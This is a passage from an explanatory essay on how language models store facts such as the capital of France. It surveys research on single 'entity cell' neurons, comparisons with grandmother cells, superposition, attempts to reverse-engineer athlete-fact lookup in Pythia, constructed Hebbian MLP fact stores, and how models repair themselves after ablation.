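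where m is the neuron's activation for the average entity, v is its activation when the prompt contains the real name, and s is a scale. With s = 1, the neuron has the activation it would have on the real name. With s = 200, it is 200 times as far from the average.

A trial counted as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Even when the questions contained the real name, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on only 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities, so Yona and colleagues reported the injection results for those 109. With the average entity alone, the model succeeded on 1.8% of them. Adding the neuron for the right entity raised this to 63.3%, but adding a neuron for a different entity left it at 1.8%. The neuron therefore does much more than make the model treat "X" as some famous name.

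One neuron was usually as good as several. Of the 79 entities, 41 passed with the top neuron alone and 42 passed with up to five neurons.

Yona and colleagues tried nine scales between 1 and 200 for each entity and reported the best one, which they concede may make the results too optimistic. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If each scale had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of nine tries would succeed about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%. The bigger problem is that a scale of 200 puts the neuron far outside its normal range. In ordinary text, dozens of neurons might identify Obama together, each pushing the residual stream a little in the right direction. One of them could then replace the others if amplified enough. The experiment shows that one amplified neuron can be sufficient, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that neuron.

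Starting from an average entity also helps. The other neurons in the layer already have activations typical of a well-known name, so the chosen neuron only has to determine which one. Yona and colleagues make this point, and say that the method tests whether a single neuron can move the model among entities, not whether it can reconstruct an entity on its own.

It is also not entirely clear that each neuron gives access to several facts. The 109 questions apparently cover 79 entities, with at most two questions each, so only about 30 entities had two answerable questions. A neuron that raised the logits of words often found near "Obama" could put "Michelle" among the top five whatever the question. Yona and colleagues mention this priming as a limitation. Asking many questions about each entity, and checking that the answer changes each time, would be a stronger test.

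### Reading "Paris" and predicting "Paris"

L1-N231 differs from a neuron whose output promotes the token "Paris". It fires when the model reads about Paris, and 26 more layers follow it. On a question such as "Which country is Paris in?", it helps the model produce "France", so its vocabulary projection need not favour "Paris". The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't mention Paris, so L1-N231 probably contributes little there. The entity cell to look for in that prompt would be one for France.

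An entity cell adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever the question. For Obama, that vector would have to lead to "Michelle" on a question about his wife and to "Hawaii" on one about his birthplace. The vector might only identify Obama, as a customer number identifies a person without containing their address, and later layers would then supply the facts. Or it might contain many of his attributes, from which attention later selects the relevant one.

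Yona and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the neurons as giving access to "distributed factual circuits". Their experiments don't exclude the second, but the neurons' position makes it less likely, because Geva and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 suggest that many early MLP blocks add information about a subject. A direct test would inject the Obama neuron and disable the MLP blocks in the next several layers. If the model still answered correctly, the neuron's own value would probably contain the answers.

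*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) provides evidence from four other models that the subject's position controls the answer until late in the network. Agarwal copied the whole residual stream at one position from one prompt to another. In early or middle layers, copying the vector at "Japan" into the position of "France" switched the model's answer to the one for Japan in 90% to 100% of cases. Copying the vector at the final position in those layers worked only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed, and copying worked 2% to 4% of the time at the subject and 88% to 97% at the final position. In Llama 3 8B, the reversal came around layers 20 to 22 of 32.

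These results fit the idea that an early neuron at the name can affect the answer through many later steps. But the experiment can't establish Agarwal's further conclusion that the delay is one of "routing", not of "knowledge". In the first layers, the vector at "Japan" is still close to the token's initial embedding, so copying it is almost the same as typing "Japan" in place of "France". The model would then give the answer for Japan even if it had not yet retrieved any facts about the country.

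For the same reason, the Obama neuron is evidence that a neuron gives access to knowledge about an entity, and some evidence against the claim that the neuron stores a fact. If reversing it damages many answers about Obama, it isn't specific to any one of them. The link between Obama and Hawaii could still be stored in other neurons, in attention or in both.

### Other models

The evidence is much weaker outside the Qwen family. In the comparison below, an entity passed the injection test if the answer's probability was at least 30% of what it was with the real name, and clearly higher than with no injection or with another entity's neuron. Yona and colleagues again chose the best scale, and used up to five neurons.

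| Model | Entities passing the ablation test, of 200 | Of these, passing the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |

Only five of the 200 entities passed both tests in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues traced the capital of Texas. OLMo's injection results look as good as Qwen2.5's but come from a much smaller group, and reversing a neuron in OLMo also reduced recall about the control entity. In these four models, other spellings and translations of a name led to the same top neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. The top neurons were also generally spread over more layers and lay deeper in the network.

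Even the newer Qwen3-8B gave mixed results. Its candidate neurons are mostly in early layers, but the comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues also reported a comparison of London with Paris, which showed a clearer difference. The model's candidate for Paris is neuron 10547 in layer 2, so knowing where a "Paris neuron" is in one model doesn't help to find one in another.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the differences might come from the training data. The search may also be responsible, because two prompts per entity may not be enough to find a good neuron. A search for single neurons will also always do poorly in a model that identifies entities through combinations of neurons. The low counts therefore don't show that these models identify entities in a fundamentally different way.

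Yona and colleagues report that single-neuron effects are common but not universal, and are clearest for popular entities. Their most complete evidence comes from one dataset and one model. They describe entity cells as "reproducible but model-dependent access points for factual retrieval", and acknowledge that models may also retrieve the facts in other ways.

### Grandmother cells

Yona and colleagues also call their results broadly consistent with the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that in the 1960s Lettvin suggested that some brain cells respond to a familiar person, such as one's grandmother, and Konorski similarly suggested that cells or groups of cells respond to complex objects. The strict version of the hypothesis requires more than a selective response. Bowers's definition, quoted in *An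 extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that a neuron code for one familiar thing and not directly contribute to representing anything else.

The best-known candidates are neurons recorded in epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Such neurons also respond to a person's written and spoken name, much as L1-N231 responds to Paris in different scripts.

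Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, explain why such a neuron may represent more than one person. A typical session lasts half an hour and uses about 100 pictures. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and a neuron responds to 100 of them. If the session used pictures of 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random, the neuron would respond to one on average and look perfectly selective. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each neuron helps to represent between 50 and 150 people or objects, and that fewer than a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons represent any given one. They treat these figures as upper limits, partly because the patients saw pictures that were personally familiar and partly because the most selective neurons are hard to detect.

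Some neurons responded to more than one concept, and the concepts were usually related. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Yona and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Quian Quiroga and colleagues for the hypothesis, but its title describes the coding as "sparse but not 'grandmother-cell'". In sparse coding, a small group of neurons represents each concept, and each neuron can belong to several groups.

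Not everyone accepts this distinction. Bowers defended coding by single neurons in 2009, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied to him in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). Barwich later wrote in *The Value of Failure in Science* that grandmother cells had never become a success. A 2020 commentary on that paper objected that grandmother cells were the same thing as the neurons found in patients. It argued that a neuron can't be part of a population code if its activity has a meaning of its own. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions, but experiments can test whether a neuron also responds to other things.

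The same sampling problem applies to entity cells. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of all the entities Qwen2.5-7B stores facts about, it will fire on about one of the 200 in the sample, and the list of top neurons could look just as orderly as it does now. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid may be the equivalent of Aniston and Kudrow. The search also keeps only the top neuron for each entity, so it doesn't show how many others respond to Paris. Researchers can study both questions far more thoroughly in a language model than in a patient, because they can run the model on millions of texts and record everything that makes L1-N231 fire.

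## Why would a network spread facts over many neurons?

Neurons that respond to several names, like the one for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, make a network harder to interpret, and facts that share neurons can interfere with one another. A network could instead work like a lookup table, with separate neurons for each fact, but this would use up neurons very quickly.

### A table with its own neurons for each fact

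Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built such a table. They were studying how a one-layer transformer learns to retrieve facts, so they needed an MLP block whose contents they knew exactly. The block has three neurons for every pairing of a subject with a possible answer. For France and Paris, they would be:

| Key | Value |
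|---|---|
| "France" + "capital" | "Paris" |
| "France" + "Paris" | "capital" |
| "Paris" + "capital" | "France" |

With all three neurons, the block can supply whichever part of the fact is missing. If a second relation also links France to Paris, such as "largest city", the same three neurons store it too, so they correspond to a pair of names rather than strictly to one fact.

In this construction, all word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a neuron's activation is the square of its key's reading. Given "France" and "capital", the first neuron's key has a reading of 1 + 1 = 2, so its activation is 4 and "Paris" gets a score of 4. "Berlin" gets a score of 2. One point comes from the neuron for Germany and Berlin, whose key also contains "capital", and the other comes from a neuron for France and Berlin, which exists even though no relation links them. Without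 the squaring, "Paris" and "Berlin" would tie at 2.

The number of neurons is three times the number of subjects times the number of answers. For 200 countries and 200 capitals, that makes 120,000 neurons, about a quarter of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For 10,000 subjects and 10,000 answers, that makes 300 million.

Huang and colleagues chose this design because it is easy to analyse, not because it uses few neurons. If the block only had to answer questions like "What is the capital of France?", one neuron per country-capital pair would be enough, so 200 capitals would take 200 neurons. But even this smaller table can't hold more pairs than it has neurons. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, guess that models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 store more facts than they have neurons.

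It is also unrealistic to assume that the vectors are perpendicular. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, so it can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors, but the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues note that if the vectors may overlap, another construction needs fewer weights, with a total nearly proportional to the number of subjects times the number of relations.

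### How much could one neuron's weights hold?

Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has two keys and a value, each with 4,096 weights, for a total of 12,288. If each weight could hold 2 bits of information about facts, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, the neuron could hold about 24,600 bits. Choosing one capital out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A neuron that stored only the capital of France would therefore use about 0.03% of its capacity, when it could in principle store more than 3,000 such choices.

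The figure of 2 bits per weight is an assumption, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. At 0.01 bits per weight, one neuron's weights would still have room for 16 capitals.

The estimate leaves out several things. The neuron has to detect its subject and relation as well as supply the answer, though picking out one combination from a million takes only another 20 bits. The weights also have to handle different wordings and everything else the model does, such as grammar, and training may not pack facts together efficiently.

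A more basic limitation is that no neuron can use this capacity alone. Because its value is fixed, a neuron can promote "Paris" over "Rome" for France and "Rome" over "Paris" for Italy only if its activation changes sign, and a change of sign can separate only two answers. The spare capacity is therefore useful only if several neurons work together on each fact.

### Six capitals in four neurons

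Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons. In the following made-up example, four neurons store six capitals. Each country activates a different pair of neurons, and each neuron's value promotes the capitals of all the countries that activate it.

| Neuron | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A | France, Italy, Spain | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| B | France, Peru, Kenya | Paris, Lima, Nairobi |
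| C | Italy, Peru, Japan | Rome, Lima, Tokyo |
| D | Spain, Kenya, Japan | Madrid, Nairobi, Tokyo |

France activates neurons A and B, which both promote "Paris", giving it a score of 2. "Rome", "Madrid", "Lima" and "Nairobi" get 1 each, and "Tokyo" gets 0. The points that go to wrong capitals are interference. If each point adds 3 logits, and these six capitals are the only possible outputs, the model gives "Paris" a probability of about 83%.

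Neuron B seems puzzling on its own because nothing obvious connects France, Peru and Kenya. Researchers call a neuron that fires on several unrelated things polysemantic. Neuron A would seem easier to interpret, and someone might label it "southern European capitals", but it has the same role as B. Both help produce the answer by promoting "Paris", but neither distinguishes Paris from the other capitals it promotes, so the fact is in their combination.

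Saving two neurons out of six isn't much, but larger codes save far more. If we split 49 neurons into seven groups of seven and each fact uses one neuron from each group, we can choose 343 combinations so that no two share more than two neurons. If each fact has a different answer, the right answer gets a score of 7 and no wrong answer gets more than 2. Each neuron fires for 49 subjects, and removing it only lowers the right answer's score for them from 7 to 6.

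Chughtai and colleagues found contributions that add up in the same way, but the components they studied had recognisable roles. A code can also work with arbitrary groups.

Codes like these fail when too many subjects are active at once. If the same vector contained both France and Japan, all four neurons would fire and all six capitals would score 2. Nanda and colleagues point out that this rarely matters for facts, because a model can look up Michael Jordan at the token "Jordan" and Babe Ruth at "Ruth". Facts are unusually easy to compress because the model never needs to look up both people at the same position.

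### Evidence that neurons are shared

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of the text from neuron activations, and limited how many neurons each classifier could use. If a classifier does well with one neuron, that neuron may represent the property by itself, but if the classifier needs several, the property is probably spread over them.

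Many neurons in the early layers fired on many unrelated phrases, and the models represented compounds such as "social security" with combinations of these neurons. Statistics of the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. But some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues caution that their methods can't establish that a neuron responds to only one thing.

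Nearly all the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in the first six of its 28 layers, and Gurnee and colleagues found the most sharing in the early layers of Pythia. The two findings are compatible if an entity cell also fires on names outside the sample of 200.

A very common fact might still get its own neuron, because training minimises the loss, a measure of prediction error, and not the number of neurons. Suppose a dedicated neuron would raise the probability of the right answer from 90% to 99%. That would reduce the loss by about 0.095 each time the fact comes up, or about 95 in total for a fact that comes up 1,000 times in a billion tokens. If the neuron instead gave the same improvement to 100 rare facts that each come up once, the total reduction would be only about 9.5. Using the neuron for the common fact would therefore reduce the loss more, even though the fact would take up almost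 none of the neuron's capacity.

Gurnee and colleagues cite research on toy networks that fits this reasoning. Those networks gave the most common and important features their own neurons or dimensions, and rarer features increasingly had to share. It isn't known how common a fact has to be to get its own neuron or dimension in a full-sized language model.

### Taking apart a lookup table for athletes

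Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out, neuron by neuron, how a trained model stores facts in superposition. They studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, because it was the smallest model they found that could do this well. Athletes were a good choice because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to combine the two names.

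In each prompt, the team gave an example about golf and then asked for the sport of an athlete who plays baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The model could still have guessed some of these answers without having stored them.

The team then removed as much of the model as possible without losing the ability to name the sport. Three stages remained:

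1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies information about the first name to the last token of the name, where it is added to information about the surname.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector that contains the sport.
3. Later attention heads carry the sport to the final token.

Replacing the third stage with a linear readout, built from the weights of one attention head and the unembedding, lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. After further simplifications, the five MLP blocks still produced the right sport for 86% of athletes with two-token names, compared with about 33% for guessing. The team had isolated a lookup table of about 50,000 neurons inside a trained language model, but still had to explain how it worked.

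The Google DeepMind team's simplest hypothesis resembles the four-neuron code. Each neuron responds to several athletes' full names, each name activates several neurons, and these neurons directly write all the facts the model has stored about the athlete. The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed.

Cutting the connections between the five blocks damaged recall, especially cutting those from layer 2. This means the blocks depend on each other's outputs, which they wouldn't if every neuron read the name directly.

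The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. How much a neuron mattered for one fact had almost no relation to how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

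Finally, the neurons that affect the readout should be the ones that combine the first name with the surname. The team measured this with the quantity

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael, other surname) − a(other first name, Jordan) + a(neither)

where a is the neuron's average activation on names of each kind. If a neuron merely adds up its responses to the two names, the excess is zero. If it responds only to the full name, the excess is positive. The team compared the excess before and after each neuron's activation function, to find out where the combining happened. For a typical athlete, only about 23% of the effect on the readout came from neurons that did the combining themselves and fed the readout directly. Earlier neurons had already done much of the work.

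In the test on Michael Jordan, the team also found no sign of an entity cell for Jordan. Such a neuron would give access to knowledge about him in general, so it should have mattered for all nine facts. But the test covered one person in one model, and it left out layers 0 and 1, so it could have missed a neuron like the Paris neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, which is in layer 1. Removing single neurons can also understate their importance if other neurons compensate.

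### Hashing and lookup

Names cause a problem that the four-neuron code doesn't have. Suppose a neuron's key is the sum of "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan", so that it fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It will fire just as strongly for "Tim Jordan", because that name also matches two of the four parts.

The team's second hypothesis was that the model solves this in two steps. The early blocks would convert each full name into a nearly unique vector, so that the vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" are no more alike than those for two unrelated names. Programmers call this kind of scrambling hashing. Neurons in later blocks could then respond to the vectors of many basketball players without also responding to mixtures of their names.

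The pure form of this hypothesis, in which the early blocks only scramble names, is false. If it were true, the sport would not be readable from the residual stream until the lookup began. A linear classifier could identify the sport about half the time from just the summed name tokens, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers. Some athletes probably have a name distinctive enough to indicate their sport by itself. The early blocks also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although pure hashing should treat them alike.

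Some evidence supported a weaker version. If a block simply added its responses to first names and surnames, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same average as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most blocks went 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking this equality, compared with 20% to 40% for blocks with randomly shuffled weights. The classifier's accuracy also rose noticeably between layers 4 and 5, as expected if lookup was concentrated there. The team thought hashing was probably part of the explanation, but found the weaker version "extremely hard to falsify".

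### A neuron for baseball

Although most of the lookup was spread out, the team found one neuron, L5N6045, with a clear role. In random pairs of a baseball player and an athlete from another sport, it fired more strongly for the baseball player about 89% of the time.

Replacing the neuron's activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The probability of a typical correct answer fell from roughly 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which lowered that probability to about 57%. These are large effects for one neuron out of 50,000, but the model could still usually name the sport.

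L5N6045 partly amplifies the existing baseball signal, because its key and value point in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.456, where 1 would mean the same direction). But amplification can't be its only role, because when the team removed the directions associated with that signal from the key, the neuron's accuracy at telling baseball players from other athletes fell only from about 89% to 83%. The neuron seems to respond to something else about the players as well.

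The baseball neuron represents a sport rather than a particular player, so it is closer to a neuron for capitals in general than to one for the capital of France. Baseball is the right answer for many athletes, which may be why the model uses one of its limited neurons for it. Even so, the neuron doesn't seem to be only for baseball, since on Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on part of "goalkeeping".

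### Why the team gave up

The team judged that they had mostly failed. They knew which blocks looked up the sport and had ruled out some simple explanations, but they couldn't explain how the weights turned a name into a sport. Nanda later called the results fairly negative and concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches.

Nanda and colleagues suggest there may be little to explain. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so a network has to memorise each fact separately. Nothing in training favours organising these facts in a way that people can follow. They recommend treating the early blocks as a lookup table and studying how later parts of the model use its output.

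The failure is only weak evidence that facts are spread over many neurons. The team tested two main hypotheses, and 1,500 facts may be too few to work out what 50,000 neurons do. The failed predictions are stronger evidence, because they show that recall depended on several blocks working together. They count against a lookup table in which one neuron detects the name and promotes the sport, but also against the simplest form of superposition.

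### Building an MLP that stores facts

Another way to study storage is to construct an MLP block that holds a chosen set of facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built such a block in two parts. The first converts each subject's vector into a short code, and the second expands the code into the vector for the answer. The code can be short because random projections usually keep vectors distinguishable even when they greatly reduce the number of entries. For F facts, the number of entries in the code only has to grow in proportion to log F.

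The block worked in a one-layer transformer, which recalled more than 99% of the facts. But Dugan and colleagues had to impose restrictions that real language models don't have. They removed the residual connections and froze some of the attention weights so that the transformer would read the facts from the MLP instead of bypassing it or memorising them elsewhere.

Several of the same researchers then found a simpler method. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct a block as follows:

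1. Give every neuron two random keys, and let its activation be the product of their readings.
2. Record every neuron's activation on every subject.
3. For each neuron, multiply every answer's vector by the neuron's activation on the matching subject, and add up the results. The sum is the neuron's value.

An invented example with four neurons and two facts shows why this works. The last two columns give what each neuron adds to the scores when the subject is France:

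| Activation on France | Activation on Japan | Added to "Paris" | Added to "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.49 | −0.28 |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| | Sum | 1.64 | −0.04 |

Each neuron's contribution to "Paris" is the square of its activation on France, which can't be negative. Its contribution to "Tokyo" is the product of two unrelated activations, which is positive about as often as negative. Over many neurons, the contributions to the right answer add up while those to wrong answers mostly cancel. This old idea is called a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

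In this block, practically every neuron contributes to every fact, because each neuron's value contains all the answers. The block is a very clear example of distributed storage, since it stores the capital of France without any neuron being specific to France.

### How many facts fit?

Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the block's output gives the right answer a higher score than every other answer. The margin is the difference between the right answer's score and a competitor's. If the vectors for subjects and answers are spread evenly in all directions, their main theorem puts a lower limit on the smallest margin for any fact:

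smallest margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

Here F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the number of entries in each vector and C is a constant. The 1 comes from the right answer, and the square root is the most that interference can subtract. All facts are stored if the margin is positive, which requires m × d to be larger than a constant times F log F. The number of weights is proportional to m × d, so the number needed grows in proportion to F log F.

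If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights can't grow more slowly with the number of facts in any other design. Choosing one of F answers for each of F subjects takes F log₂ F bits, so the weights must hold at least that many. But the theorem allows weights of unlimited precision, and with limited precision, Garcia and colleagues' construction needs more bits than the minimum by a further logarithmic factor.

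For a million facts and vectors of length 4,096, F log F / d is about 3,400 (using natural logarithms). The block would need this many neurons multiplied by a constant, whereas a table with one neuron per fact would need a million. The block would therefore need fewer neurons than the table as long as the constant is below about 300.

Garcia and colleagues also tested the theory on blocks they had built, and the margins closely matched the predicted pattern. An improved version, which fits the weights to the facts instead of choosing the keys at random, needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than an earlier construction. It still needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained in the usual way on the same number of facts.

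Real word vectors are not spread evenly, and the theorem's general version includes penalties for vectors that are close together. If the vectors for France and Belgium are similar, neurons will have similar activations on both, so the interference between Paris and Brussels won't cancel as well. Attention also passes a slightly noisy version of the subject to the MLP, so a margin barely above zero isn't enough. In one-layer transformers that had to find the subject among irrelevant tokens, the improved version needed at most three times as many weights as trained MLPs.

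In another experiment, Garcia and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer a separately trained MLP containing facts about books and their authors. They then replaced it with an MLP in which 10% of the facts were different. The transformer gave the new answers without further training and scored 0.999 on a standard measure of editing, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. This shows that a whole MLP block can serve as a replaceable store of facts, at least in a model designed for it, but it is weak evidence about how the facts are divided among the block's neurons.

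### From possible networks to trained ones

These constructions prove that a network can store facts efficiently without giving any of them its own neuron, though language models may not store facts this way.

The title "MLPs are Hebbians" refers to a theorem that any MLP can be rewritten as a kind of Hebbian memory of its stored examples, after a correction for neurons that tend to fire together, provided that this correction is mathematically possible. The theorem only rewrites the same function in a different form, and it also holds for an MLP with exactly one neuron per fact, so it doesn't show whether a trained MLP spreads its facts over many neurons.

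How pretrained models store facts remains an open question, according to *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a plainer account of the work by Garcia, Liu and colleagues. The paper cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) and Morris and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate. If so, most facts can't each take up a whole neuron, since that would leave nearly all of the neuron's capacity unused.

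However, an average over many facts leaves room for exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B could devote one neuron to each of 1,000 very common facts and use only 0.2% of its MLP neurons. The theory can't be used to identify such exceptions because it treats all facts as equally important, even though some appear in text far more often than others. The capital of France is among the most common facts, so it is one of the most likely to have its own neuron.

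## What happens to a fact when neurons or layers are taken away?

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", whose logit is 6 higher than that of the runner-up, "Lyon". One neuron contributes 1.2 of this lead. If we set the neuron's activation to zero and nothing else changes, the lead falls to 4.8. The model still answers "Paris", but "Paris" is now about 120 times as likely as "Lyon", down from about 400 times. So a neuron can contribute to an answer even when removing it leaves the answer unchanged.

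If five such neurons supply the whole lead, "Paris" is still the top answer after any four are removed. Someone who removed them one at a time and recorded only the top answer would conclude that none of them matters. Recording logits avoids this mistake. But the calculation also assumes that the rest of the model behaves the same after a removal, which it usually doesn't.

### Repairs after a removal

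McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. To remove an attention or MLP block, they replaced its output at the final position with its output on other prompts. They compared the resulting change in the top answer's logit with the block's direct effect on that logit. The change should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose whatever information the block gave them, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

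Two reactions explain the difference. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention block in layer 18, for example, the attention block in layer 20 raised the answer's logit by more than it had before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks also tend to lower the leading token's logit, and they lowered it less when attention promoted that token less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the same were true of the Paris neuron, removing it would reduce the lead by only 0.36. But a block contains thousands of neurons, and removing one may not set off the same reactions.

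In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the effect of removing smaller parts, single attention heads, on ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up about 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes the right token's logit rose after the removal. Some of the repair came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase earlier components' output. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

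Perhaps 30% of the repair needs no backup component at all. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the normalisation before the unembedding divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining logits grow. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, the lead in the Paris example becomes

(6 − 1.2) × S/S′

With a ratio of 1.02, the lead is 4.9 instead of 4.8. Whether the divisor shrinks can depend on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small model, on the tokens where it helped most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, but on only about 91% when they replaced it with the head's output from another text.

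It seems odd that a model can repair damage it never suffers in normal use. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout can't be the reason. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in undamaged models that could explain some of the apparent repair. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

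This correction develops during training, and a layer corrects more when the layer before it writes more. Removing a neuron would therefore also remove the correction to its output, so the final logit would change by less than the neuron's direct effect even if no other component compensated for the loss. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers, so it isn't clear how much of a single neuron's output the next layer cancels. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so this correction can't explain repair in every model.

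### Switching off thousands of units

If an answer depends on many small contributions, it should survive the loss of a few and fail once enough are gone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested this in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They looked for units tied to a relation, such as a company's CEO or a landmark's country, whatever the entity. For each of 12 relations, they proceeded as follows:

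1. Collect prompts for the relation that the model answers correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and four times as many prompts for other relations.
2. Average each unit's output over all the tokens of each prompt.
3. Score how well this average separates the relation's prompts from the others. The score, called average precision, is 1 if all of the relation's prompts rank above all the others.
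4. Select the 3,000 units with the highest scores.

Llama 2's MLP neurons are gated, and Liu and colleagues counted each neuron's gate reading and linear reading as two separate units. They also counted every entry of the MLP block's output vector as a unit, so the smaller model has 835,584 units but only about 352,000 MLP neurons. Setting either reading to zero switches off one neuron, whereas setting an output entry to zero removes a small part of every neuron's contribution to the block's output.

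Liu and colleagues then set the selected units to zero and asked the models about 50 new facts per relation, which shared no entities with the prompts used for selection. Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random units made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the relation between a landmark and its country in the larger model.

In the smaller model, Liu and colleagues also varied the number of units they switched off, from 10 to 50,000. Switching off just 50 reduced the model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on most relations didn't fall much until 3,000 or 10,000 units were off. Even with 50,000 units off, 6% of the total, the model still named about 20% of people's occupations correctly. The researchers suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer units.

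To check whether the losses accumulate, they took facts that the model got right with 1,000 units off and wrong with 3,000 off, then switched off only the extra 2,000. If those units were responsible on their own, the model should still have answered wrongly. Across the 12 relations, it did so for just 25 of 103 facts. The other 78 failed only when both groups were off. The same would happen in the Paris example if switching off the first group reduced the lead from 6 to 2 and switching off the second reduced it by 3. Paris would stay ahead after either loss alone, but the two together would exceed its lead of 6.

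Liu and colleagues also found that relations share units. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, though many of the same people also appeared in both relations. Switching off the units for star constellations made both models worse at naming a landmark's continent, perhaps because both relations involve location.

Removing units sometimes improved accuracy. In the smaller model, Liu and colleagues got more accurate answers about people's mothers when they switched off the units for any one of five other relations. They conclude that some units interfere with relations other than their own. This is plausible if relations share neurons, but chance could explain the smaller gains. Each relation had only 50 questions, so one more right answer raises accuracy by two percentage points. Switching off the units for a landmark's country also improved accuracy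 on its continent in the smaller model but reduced it in the larger one.

The selection method finds units whose output is associated with a type of question, so the units could just be responding to words such as "CEO". This is less likely because units selected with English prompts also mattered for most relations when the questions were translated into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. But the units may still only help the model recognise the type of question, without storing the answer.

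Common facts seem harder to remove. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object appear together in Dolma, a public text collection. For most relations, facts that survived the loss of 3,000 units were more frequent than facts that didn't. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 in the smaller one). The model may favor the right answer by a wider margin when a fact is frequent, or it may store the fact in more places. Either way, we should expect the capital of France to survive most removals.

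### Which layers does a fact need?

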